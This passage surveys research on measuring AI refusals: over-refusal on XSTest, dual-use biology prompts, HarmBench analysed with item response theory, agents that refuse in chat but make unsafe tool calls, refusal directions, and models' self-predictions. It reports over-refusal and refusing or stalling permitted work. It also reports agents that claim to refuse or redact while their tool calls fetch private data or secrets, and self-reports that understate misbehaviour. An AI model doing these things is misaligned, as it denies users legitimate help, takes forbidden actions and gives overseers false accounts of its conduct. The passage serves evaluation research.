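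Weidener and colleagues used five labels instead of two. Their main test uses sets of three prompts that request help with protein design. Within a set, the task stays the same but the target changes from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous germ, and then to a toxin or a protein from a more tightly controlled germ. They call the third prompt in each set "dual-use" because the work could serve medicine or do harm. The table shows how three models replied to these prompts.

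| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Indirect refusal | Direct refusal | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 16.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 64.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% | 3.8% |

If only direct and indirect refusals count, Grok refused 82% of the time and Gemini 17%. If partial answers also count, the figures are 84% and 81%, which means the two models gave full answers about equally often. Neither rule is obviously right, because the safety of a partial answer depends on which details it leaves out, and the label doesn't record those.

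The paper defines its main refusal rate inconsistently. The methods section counts direct refusals and unusable replies, while the results section counts direct and indirect refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini refuses 31% of dual-use prompts by the first definition and 42% by the second.

### Why a refusal rate needs an over-refusal rate

A program that answers every message with "I cannot help with that" refuses 100% of harmful prompts and 100% of harmless ones. Youden's J, a simple measure of how well a model tells the two apart, subtracts one rate from the other:

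J = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the refusal rate on harmful prompts gives a score that accounts for both. A program that refuses every prompt scores 1 − 1 = 0. A program that refuses nothing also scores 0, and one that refuses at random scores 0 on average. A model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one scores 1.

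XSTest is designed to detect both models that refuse everything and models that refuse nothing. Its 250 safe prompts contain words that often appear in dangerous requests, and its 200 unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and its unsafe partner asks how to kill a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both prompts alike. Other safe prompts use figures of speech or ask about violence in video games or facts about historical events.

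When Röttger and colleagues ran the test in 2023, they found models near both extremes. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused all but one of the unsafe prompts and partly refused that one, but also fully or partly refused 60% of the safe ones. An early Mistral model answered all but four of the safe prompts but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Each model would have looked excellent if tested on only one of the two kinds of prompt. Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. That would also help explain Golchin and Wetter's result, since a model that refuses because of a word may stop refusing when the word is removed.

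Those models are long out of date, but the biology test shows the same problem in newer ones. J in this table compares the harmless human proteins with the dual-use targets.

| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | J | Refused, openly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
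| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 | 1.3% |

The first four models would tie on a test with only openly dangerous prompts. In the main test, Kimi refused the most prompts but hardly distinguished between them, while Grok ranked seventh for refusals and first for J. Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Refusals of dual-use prompts couldn't rise because they were already at 100%.

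One weakness of J is that it depends on which prompts are counted as deserving a refusal. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a model isn't clearly wrong to answer them. Replacing them with the openly dangerous prompts raises Gemini's J from 0.13 to 0.92. J also gives the rate of needless refusals the same weight as the rate of harmful answers. Röttger and colleagues think it reasonable to tolerate some needless refusals if this makes a model significantly safer, and that seems right for nerve agents. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers choose their own weights.

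Models with the same score on harmful prompts can respond very differently to safe ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples that began with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, and another on examples that gave only the reason. Both versions complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful prompts, but the first answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts and the second answered 71%. On another harmful set, the first complied with 2% of prompts and the second with 6%, so the gain in helpfulness may have come with a small loss of safety.

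### One average for several tendencies

The last step is to average the labels. The average is a sensible measure of one attribute only if all the prompts test that attribute. Stewart and colleagues checked this for the HELM Safety leaderboard, using results for 81 models. They counted a reply as a pass only if both LLM judges gave it full marks.

Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of them, AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest's unsafe prompts, are nearly saturated, with pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94, so they could at best distinguish between weaker models than these. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67, which left enough variation to study. After the researchers dropped two items, it had 398: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 that put the request inside a longer context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text.

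The researchers used item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing. If a student fails a question, either the student is weak or the question is hard. A table of which students passed which questions allows a statistician to estimate both. In a common version with one attribute, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is how strongly the model tends to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models with a stronger tendency to refuse from those with a weaker one. A version with three attributes gives each model three values of θ, one for each type of request.

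To compare the versions, the researchers fitted each one to four-fifths of the results and used it to predict the rest. They repeated this with five different splits. Log-loss measures the error in such predictions as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version assigned to the actual result, so lower is better. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every item would score about 0.63.

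The best one-attribute version scored 0.322 and the three-attribute version 0.258. This means the first gave the actual result a probability of about 72%, as a geometric average, and the second about 77%. The three-attribute version scored better in all five splits. A version with seven attributes, one for each area of harm, scored 0.255. The data are therefore evidence against a single attribute, but they don't establish how many there are.

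The tendencies are correlated. The first attribute accounts for most of the improvement over the naive forecaster. The tendency to refuse direct requests and the tendency to refuse requests inside a longer context have a correlation of 0.785, so a model with one usually has the other. Copyright is less closely related to these two, with correlations of 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers suggest that whether a model can reproduce a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with judging a request harmful.

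To test whether the copyright items explained the whole result, they removed those items and compared a one-attribute model with a two-attribute model. The two-attribute model still predicted better, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This is weaker evidence than the main result because this type of one-attribute model had performed oddly on the full set. It scored 0.470 there, while a simpler special case of it scored 0.330. Its published fit statistics imply that it also did worse than the simpler model on its training data. A more flexible model shouldn't do worse there, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The main comparison doesn't rely on this model.

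The researchers also compared developers. If HarmBench measures one tendency, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model in which that tendency is equally strong should be equally likely to pass any given item. When the researchers matched models on a single score, 13 of the 398 items failed this check. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item failed. A second statistical method found 17 failures with the single score and two with separate scores.

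The drop would be expected if the single score had mixed several tendencies, but the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Models from one company also share training methods, so they aren't independent cases. And the researchers estimated the separate tendencies from the same items they were checking, which could hide real differences between the developers.

"Tendency to refuse" is therefore too broad a name for what HarmBench's average measures in these models. A hypothetical model that refuses every direct and contextual request but reproduces all the copyrighted texts would pass 298 of 398 items, or 75%. A second that refuses every contextual and copyright request but complies with 100 of the 199 direct ones would get the same score, although most people would consider it far more dangerous.

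The audit covers one release of one leaderboard, and its pass marks depend on LLM judges. A different grader or pass mark could change the pattern. The study also didn't test whether any tendency causes the scores, which is the other half of Borsboom and colleagues' standard for validity.

### What a refusal score can still do

A score that measures several attributes at once can still be useful. Stewart and colleagues accept that such a score can be used to rank models overall, and that this is enough for some purposes. Researchers can use a refusal score to compare models on requests like those in the test, as long as the models don't all score near the maximum.

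Rankings can also stay the same despite some of the labelling problems. Röttger and colleagues graded five model setups by hand, by phrase matching and with GPT-4, and got the same broad ranking each time. The percentages were much less stable. A Mistral model with a safety-minded system prompt fully or partially refused 96.5% of unsafe prompts according to human graders, but 67% according to phrase matching. Comparing one company's published percentage with another's is therefore risky unless both used the same grading rule.

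Very low scores are also informative. In the biology test, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only one of 75 attempts to get openly dangerous help, which is not reassuring whatever the models' hidden attributes are.

A school choosing a chatbot needs one that declines blunt requests for weapons or drugs but still answers a pupil who asks what happened in a war. To check for this, the school can reasonably use refusal rates on direct requests and on XSTest's safe prompts. These rates are much less useful for predicting how the chatbot will respond to a pupil who words a harmful request carefully, or what it will do if the school gives it access to pupils' files.

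## Refusing in chat and acting through tools

A chatbot with access to pupils' files can do harm through its actions even when its messages are harmless. Developers give language models tools, which are functions in other software that fetch a record, send a message or move money. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured command that names the function and fills in its settings. A call to look up a pupil might have one setting for the pupil's number and another for whether to include private details. If the model sets the second to "true" without permission, it has tried to obtain data it shouldn't have, even if it refuses the request in its message to the user.

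Researchers call a model that works through tools an agent. Most refusal training and most refusal benchmarks deal only with text.

### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on matched requests in chat and with tools available. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half of them are harmful. Each request has three versions. In the chat version, the model can only reply in words. In the ordinary tool version, it has five tools suited to the field, such as one that retrieves a patient's record in healthcare or one that changes a grade in education. The pressured tool version adds wording like that used in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

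A tool call counts as unsafe if it breaks one of 20 fixed rules, each forbidding one action for one tool. A call breaks a rule if, for example, it asks for protected health information, leaves out a required approval number, or sends data to an unapproved outside address. A short program checks the call's settings, so an apology in the reply can't affect the result. The rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of runs with harmless requests, depending on the model.

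Labelling the chat replies required an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5. Its labels matched those of another Anthropic model on 97.4% of 538 examples, although two models from the same company may share some errors.

The main measure is conditioned divergence, which counts only the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

Conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

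Alibaba's model Qwen3-14B received 384 harmful requests and refused about 289 of them in chat. In the ordinary tool version, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
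| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to make an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused. Comparing only the models' chat refusals would not have revealed this difference.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's figures for Llama are inconsistent. In the main results, Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests. In the later experiments, the unmodified model's rate was between 45% and 61%. The paper doesn't explain the change, and the other models' rates changed much less. If the higher figures are right, Llama's divergence may be closer to Qwen's.

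A chat refusal is still some evidence that the model won't make an unsafe tool call. In all five models, unsafe calls were less common after a chat refusal than without one. The published rates imply that Qwen had refused in chat about 79% of the requests that led to no unsafe call and about 72% of those that led to one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. For the other four models the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.4, about as weak as the evidence from the nerve agent refusal when 80% of unsafe chatbots also refuse.

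Gupta and colleagues measure divergence only on requests that a model refused in chat, so that its overall refusal rate can't raise or lower the result. This removes the arithmetic effect of the refusal rate, but each model is then judged on a different set of requests. Mistral refused only 44% of all the requests in chat, and these may have been the most blatant. A model that also refuses subtle requests is judged on a larger number of difficult cases.

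All five models are small or mid-sized and came out in 2024 and 2025. They were well behind the strongest models by the time the study appeared.

### Models that seldom use their tools

Cohere's Command-R 7B has the lowest divergence in the table, partly because it rarely used its tools. A model that never used a tool would have a divergence of zero. Command-R 7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests in the ordinary tool version, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

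The same problem affects newer models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were close to the frontier in February 2026. With a standard system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden call in 80% of the runs with harmful requests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, which included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for all six models.

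Making no tool call is often the right response to a harmful request, so leaving out the runs without calls removes the ones that Claude handled best. The remaining runs therefore don't show that Claude was no safer than the others. Interpreting the runs without calls requires knowing how often the model uses its tools when the request is harmless.

The overall share of runs without a forbidden call can mislead because it includes runs in which the model made no tool calls at all. When the system prompt urged DeepSeek to use its tools, this share rose from 21% to 50%, but most of the improvement came from runs with no calls, which rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden one rose only from 14% to 22%. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why encouraging DeepSeek to use its tools made it use them less.

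Safety training can produce the same pattern. *AgentAlign* introduced a method for training agents to avoid harmful actions and reported little loss of usefulness. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) applied the method to a small Qwen model and used harder tests that required the model to complete harmless tasks with correct tool calls. The model's score fell from 64% to 17% on a test with several turns, and from 86% to 65% on another test. It had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls, so its safety score improved but it lost much of its ability to do the job.

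### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

In the matched comparison, the refusal and the unsafe call come from separate runs, but sometimes both appear in the same run. A user asked Gemma-3-27B to "quietly pull a patient's full record" without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not do this and that doing so would violate the patient's privacy. In the same turn, it called the record tool with a made-up patient number and the field for protected health information set to "true".

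In another run, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a call and would not execute it, but the log contained a real call for a privileged legal file. Gemma may have written the command as an illustration, which the surrounding software then recorded as a call. In a live system, the command could have run despite Gemma's explanation.

Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often models refuse a request in words while making a forbidden tool call. They scored the words and the calls from a single run with tools. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained refusal wording and none of the personal data they had planted in the tools, then calculated the share of these refusals that came with a forbidden call. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as putting each request once in chat and once with tools, which doesn't match this method.

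The results ranged from 1% for Claude, with a system prompt instructing it to check whether each action was authorised, to 79% for GPT-5.2, with a system prompt encouraging tool use. In the GPT-5.2 case, 211 of 266 refusals came with a forbidden tool call. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreak techniques, so these figures are not estimates of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

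They also cover two kinds of failure, because the researchers scored the final message, which comes after all the calls. One model might fetch a confidential file, read it, and then decline to share it. Another might carry out the whole forbidden action while claiming to have refused. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the call is a violation either way, since it sends a real query to the data source as soon as it runs. That's reasonable for a confidentiality rule, but a model that withholds the file protects a user's secrets better than one that completes the forbidden action.

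Some of GPT-5.2's runs are hard to explain as late caution. In these runs, the model wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply in place of personal details, but its tool call contained the actual details, including social security numbers. Anyone who read only the reply would have thought the model had protected this information.

Claude often failed after writing explicit warnings in its reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an action. In one run, Claude identified the prompt as a jailbreak and listed the security practices to follow. It then left the decision to the tools' access controls and tried to read four passwords and keys from a live system. A keyword search found such warnings in 87% of Claude's unsafe runs. The percentage is approximate because nobody checked the search against human labels.

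Legal requests had the second-highest average share of runs without a forbidden call. But with the safety-minded system prompt, they accounted for 108 of the 219 runs in which a model both refused and made a forbidden call. Words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" seem to prompt refusals very reliably but to do less to prevent the calls.

The fixed rules can also block calls as they happen. When Cartagena and Teixeira used them this way, less personal data reached the final replies of all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore separates unsafe advice, attempted calls that software blocks, and calls that change something. A system with good blocking could make many unsafe attempts but cause few harmful effects.

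### Whether the tools make the difference

In the matched comparison, the tool prompts ask the model to use specific tools, while the chat prompts never mention tools. The model may be more likely to comply with a request to "use the patient record tool" than with a general question about patient records. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording. A fourth version, with the tool wording but no tools, would help to separate them.

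Other studies suggest the wording isn't the whole explanation. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* used identical prompts in both settings and still found substantially more violations when tools were available, including for prompts the models had refused in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts that named a tool with prompts that described only the goal. The difference was significant for one of the six models, GPT-5.2, at 10 percentage points.

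The system prompt matters much more. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, adding safety instructions raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. In the matched comparison, the same kind of instruction lowered Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%. Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%, so a large gap remained. The pressure added in the third version of each request raised divergence for Qwen and Mistral but not for the other three models.

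Training is a plausible reason for the gap. Usually, people compare a model's replies and training rewards the kind they prefer. If those examples are all conversations, the model gets no direct practice in declining to act. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives this as the main explanation for harmful actions by earlier Claude models in simulated agent tests. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training used chat data without tool use, and Anthropic believes this left the model to fall back on tendencies it had learned before safety training.

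That account is the developer's description of its own models, but a separate experiment is consistent with it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 tasks with simulated tools to test four models that had already had safety training. The requests were legitimate but carried risks, so recognising a bad request wasn't enough. All four models scored poorly on safety. They improved greatly after training on safe behaviour in similar tasks, and 84% of the improvement remained after further training to be helpful. The models were evidently able to act more safely, but their earlier training hadn't taught them to do so in this setting.

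Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly affected the words. Their results count against a complete separation, because written safety instructions changed every model's tool calls. They note that testing the hypothesis would require evidence from inside the models.

### What a refusal direction is

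As a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for many harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, much as distances east and north define a direction on a map. If the direction is associated with refusing, researchers call it a refusal direction. They can then measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction, which gives a single number called the prompt's refusal activation.

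Work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 suggested that one such direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Weakening it made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

Gupta and colleagues could reproduce this only in part. Removing the direction lowered the chat refusal rate for Command-R, Mistral and Llama, but raised it for Qwen and Gemma. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check, which tests whether removing the direction leaves responses to harmless prompts mostly unchanged. In some of these models, calling the difference between harmful and harmless requests a "refusal direction" may therefore be an overstatement.

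The refusal activation was nevertheless a fairly good predictor of unsafe calls. Its reported AUC (area under the curve) was between 0.76 and 0.86 across the five models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run that led to an unsafe call has a lower refusal activation than a randomly chosen run that didn't, so the activation would put about four in five such pairs in the right order.

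If a company used the refusal activation as a warning system, the share of correct alarms would depend partly on the alarm threshold and how common unsafe calls are, neither of which is reflected in an AUC. Command-R, for example, makes unsafe calls in only about one in nine runs with harmful requests, so even a useful signal could produce mostly false alarms.

It is also unclear whether the refusal activation predicts unsafe calls specifically or just tool use. When a model called a tool in response to a harmful request, the call was unsafe between 73% and 100% of the time, so anything that predicts tool calls on these requests will also predict unsafe calls. For Command-R, predicting a call on a harmful request is the same as predicting an unsafe call, because all its calls on those requests were unsafe.

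### Why restoring the refusal signal prevented only some unsafe calls

The average refusal activation was lower when tools were available than in chat in four of the five models, and hardly changed in Llama. If the drop alone caused the unsafe calls, undoing it should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues tested this by rerunning the tool version with the refusal activation set to its value in the matching chat version.

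The Qwen test began with 300 harmful requests, about 150 of which led to an unsafe call. Restoring the signal prevented about 36 of these unsafe calls. Qwen made no call in roughly 22 of those cases and a safe call in roughly 14.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Prevented because no call was made | Prevented because the call was safe | Unsafe share of remaining calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% | 89% |
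| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% | 93% |
| Command-R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 87% | 3% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% | 96% |

Gemma began with only about 39 unsafe calls, and nearly all of its improvement came from making no call, so it may not be the exception it appears to be. In every model, most of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether the model acts much more than how safely it acts.

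The limited effect has several possible explanations. The experiment restored one number at one point in the model, while refusal may depend on several directions or several stages of processing. The direction came from chat prompts and may not be the relevant one when tools are available. The researchers also calculated a direction from the tool prompts and compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.74 and 0.80 for Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but only 0.39 for Command-R and 0.21 for Llama. Llama's refusal activation had also barely fallen, so there was little to restore.

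Strengthening the signal beyond its chat level prevented more unsafe calls but also interfered with harmless work, the internal counterpart of over-refusal. At the strongest setting that left Qwen's writing coherent, the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe call fell from 54% to 24%, while tool use on harmless requests fell from 66% to 48%. A mild adjustment to Mistral lowered its unsafe rate from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. But preventing nearly all of Mistral's or Llama's unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten harmless ones.

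### Refusing without recognising harm

Models refuse when they don't know the answer as well as when they recognise something harmful, so a strong refusal signal doesn't by itself show that the model has recognised harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one unanswerable prompt, such as a question about a person who doesn't exist, and one that asked for something sensitive about a real target. The other two prompts were slightly edited versions of these that the model could properly answer.

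For each kind of refusal, the researchers calculated the direction that separated the refused prompts from their answerable partners. At the point in the model where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. A classifier trained only on safety refusals also sorted the knowledge cases correctly 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained only on knowledge refusals sorted the safety cases correctly just 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal therefore share much of their internal signal but are not the same. Because the researchers kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, the overlap may be different in less clear-cut cases.

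In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for a wider range of prompts, divided into 11 groups that included hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

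These results help explain why the refusal signal was such a crude way to control tool use. Much of the signal appears to be a general tendency to decline, which doesn't distinguish a forbidden request for a patient's record from a permitted one.

A model can also keep refusing harmful requests while its internal activations change. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models that refused harmful requests as reliably as the originals but whose activations had moved closer to those of a harmful model. Their experiment shows that such models are possible, but the researchers don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They also cite earlier evidence that a model's representation of harm is partly separable from its decision to refuse.

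The words of a refusal can help cause it. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what it has already written. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started the replies of a base model, Olmo-3-7B, with "I'm sorry" and let the model continue. It tended to refuse both the safe and the unsafe prompts from XSTest. The apology can't have been a sign that the model had recognised harm, because the researchers had put it there.

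The likely reason is that apologies and refusals often occur together in the training data. After the supplied apology, the model's activations became more similar to those for refusal texts from its training. The researchers didn't test this by editing the data for refusals, but they did for mathematical reasoning. They took training texts in which "Okay" often opened worked solutions, replaced the word with "chicken" throughout, and trained the model on the result. When they started its replies with "Chicken", it solved 37% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited texts, so the word had acquired its effect from the text that usually followed it.

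The training that turns a base model into a chatbot could weaken or strengthen such an effect. Kim and Kim found that training on stock refusals led to more over-refusal, which suggests that chatbot training strengthens it. An apology at the start of a reply may therefore make a refusal more likely even when the request is harmless.

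## Asking models how they would behave

The cues considered so far appear while a model handles a request. An observer can also ask the model whether it would give in to a user who pushed back, or use a tool its instructions forbid. The answer is a self-report, a model's own statement of its values or of how it would behave. Self-reports are easy to collect, and they can cover situations that would be difficult or dangerous to stage. Like refusals, they are useful as evidence to the extent that they predict what the system does.

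### Turning a self-report into a prediction

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine behavioural evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning switched on and off. The evaluations test for behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating for points in an exam, demographic bias, and breaking an airline's rules while working as its customer service agent. One evaluation has no moral component and measures only accuracy.

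In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the researchers gave each model 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. When the model answered correctly, they insisted in a follow-up message that a different option was right. The model's measured rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandoned. Separately, they described this situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

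They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones across the subjects they had held back for the final test. A model would score well above zero if it predicted higher rates for the subjects on which it gave in more often. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero because it predicted that it would never give in on any subject, and identical predictions don't separate the risky subjects from the safe ones.

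Across all the evaluations and models, the average correlation was 0.04, which is close to useless. Showing each model the exact test items and asking it to predict its own result raised the average to 0.24. This increase is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the same behaviour can be predicted well without asking the model about itself.

| Information in the question | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
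|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Every column shows the correlation with the tested model's own behaviour. Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. With the exact items shown, the correlation was about 0.03 higher for the general question, which is within the margin of error.

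### How good a prediction could be

A correlation of 0.24 might be low because the models predict badly or because the measured rates are unreliable. With 20 questions per subject, a model whose true rate of giving in is 30% will often show a measured rate of 20% or 40%. Even predictions that equalled the true rates would therefore not correlate perfectly with the measured ones.

The noise ceiling is the correlation that such a perfect predictor would achieve. To estimate it, Blandfort and Pawar used each measured rate and its number of trials to simulate pairs of repeat measurements, and calculated how strongly the two repeats agreed. This agreement is the reliability of the measurement, and the ceiling is its square root:

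Ceiling = √reliability

For example, if the repeats correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a prediction that correlates at 0.24 reaches 30% of that ceiling. In the study, the predictions made with the exact items reached a median of 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the failure.

The researchers excluded cases where reliability was below 0.5 or where the model behaved the same way in every condition. GPT-5.5, for example, never took a harmful action in the simulated blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, so it had no differences between conditions to predict. The exclusions depended only on the measured behaviour, so they couldn't favour one way of asking over another.

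### Whose behaviour the answers describe

On the accuracy evaluation, predictions made with the exact items correlated at 0.43 with the models' own results. This figure alone doesn't show that the models know their own strengths, because answers about AI agents in general correlated almost as well, at 0.40, and the average of the other models' answers correlated better, at 0.62. The same subjects are hard for most models, so an answer that is true of AI systems in general will also be roughly true of the model that gives it.

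The comparison with other models' answers is slightly unfair, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their errors. A better test compares one model's answers with every model's behaviour. If the answers came from self-knowledge, they should best match that model's own behaviour. Answers given with the exact items correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

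Perhaps the models behave so similarly that there was little individual behaviour to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was with

Self-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.75, the other models' average rates account for 64% of the reliable variation, and the remaining 36% is specific to this model. The model-specific share was only about 4% for accuracy and 10% for exam cheating, so failing to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. For the airline agent's rule-breaking, the share was about 97%, which left much more room to detect self-knowledge, but the models' self-reports correlated with that behaviour at only 0.01.

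Showing models their own records didn't give them an advantage either. Models that saw their measured rates in some conditions scored 0.19 when predicting the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, scored 0.28 with the same records, though it may simply be good at reading records. When six models each read their own record and those of the other five, each predicted its own behaviour no better than the others' behaviour.

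After the researchers removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, answers given with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly from the evaluations of bias and sycophancy. This might be a little self-knowledge, or general insight into the items that the other models' behaviour doesn't reflect.

Training can also improve self-prediction. The researchers trained four models on records of how often they had answered "yes" to various categories of question, and all four became better at predicting this tendency in new categories. But the training also changed the tendency, so the records were partly out of date by the end. The training did not consistently improve the models' predictions of their behaviour on the other evaluations when they were given the exact items.

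The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models'. The estimated difference was 0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible.

### The flattering shift

Naming the model as the subject had one consistent effect, which was to make predictions more flattering to the model. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was nine points when they were shown the exact items. On the accuracy evaluation, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, although they had already predicted that self-reports would understate bad behaviour.

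In one evaluation, an agent under growing pressure can finish its task with a safe tool or with a forbidden one that works equally well. Three of the twelve models tested never used the forbidden tool. The published bias figures imply that the other nine used it about 42% of the time on average. When asked whether they would use it, all twelve said no. Because every model gave this answer, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether a model will use the tool.

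The wording of the question may be part of the explanation. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about AI agents in general invites an estimate. In a separate test of wording on the six smaller models, 72% of the answers to the first kind of question were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the second. Explaining the test more fully could also make the predictions worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would cheat in 75% of the exam cases, but its average prediction fell to zero when the question explained that cheating meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

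Lower predictions are sometimes more accurate. In the exam evaluation, models' predictions about themselves from a description were two points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, the typical size of the error was 25 points for predictions about the model itself and 27 points for predictions about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about agents in general partly because it removes much of the average understatement, but it doesn't make individual predictions more accurate.

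### Questionnaires about character

Most research on self-reports asks models to rate how much they agree with statements about their character, such as "I tend to be cautious". Many of these questionnaires were written for people. If they predict a model's behaviour badly, that might be because human traits such as extraversion don't describe how language models differ from one another.

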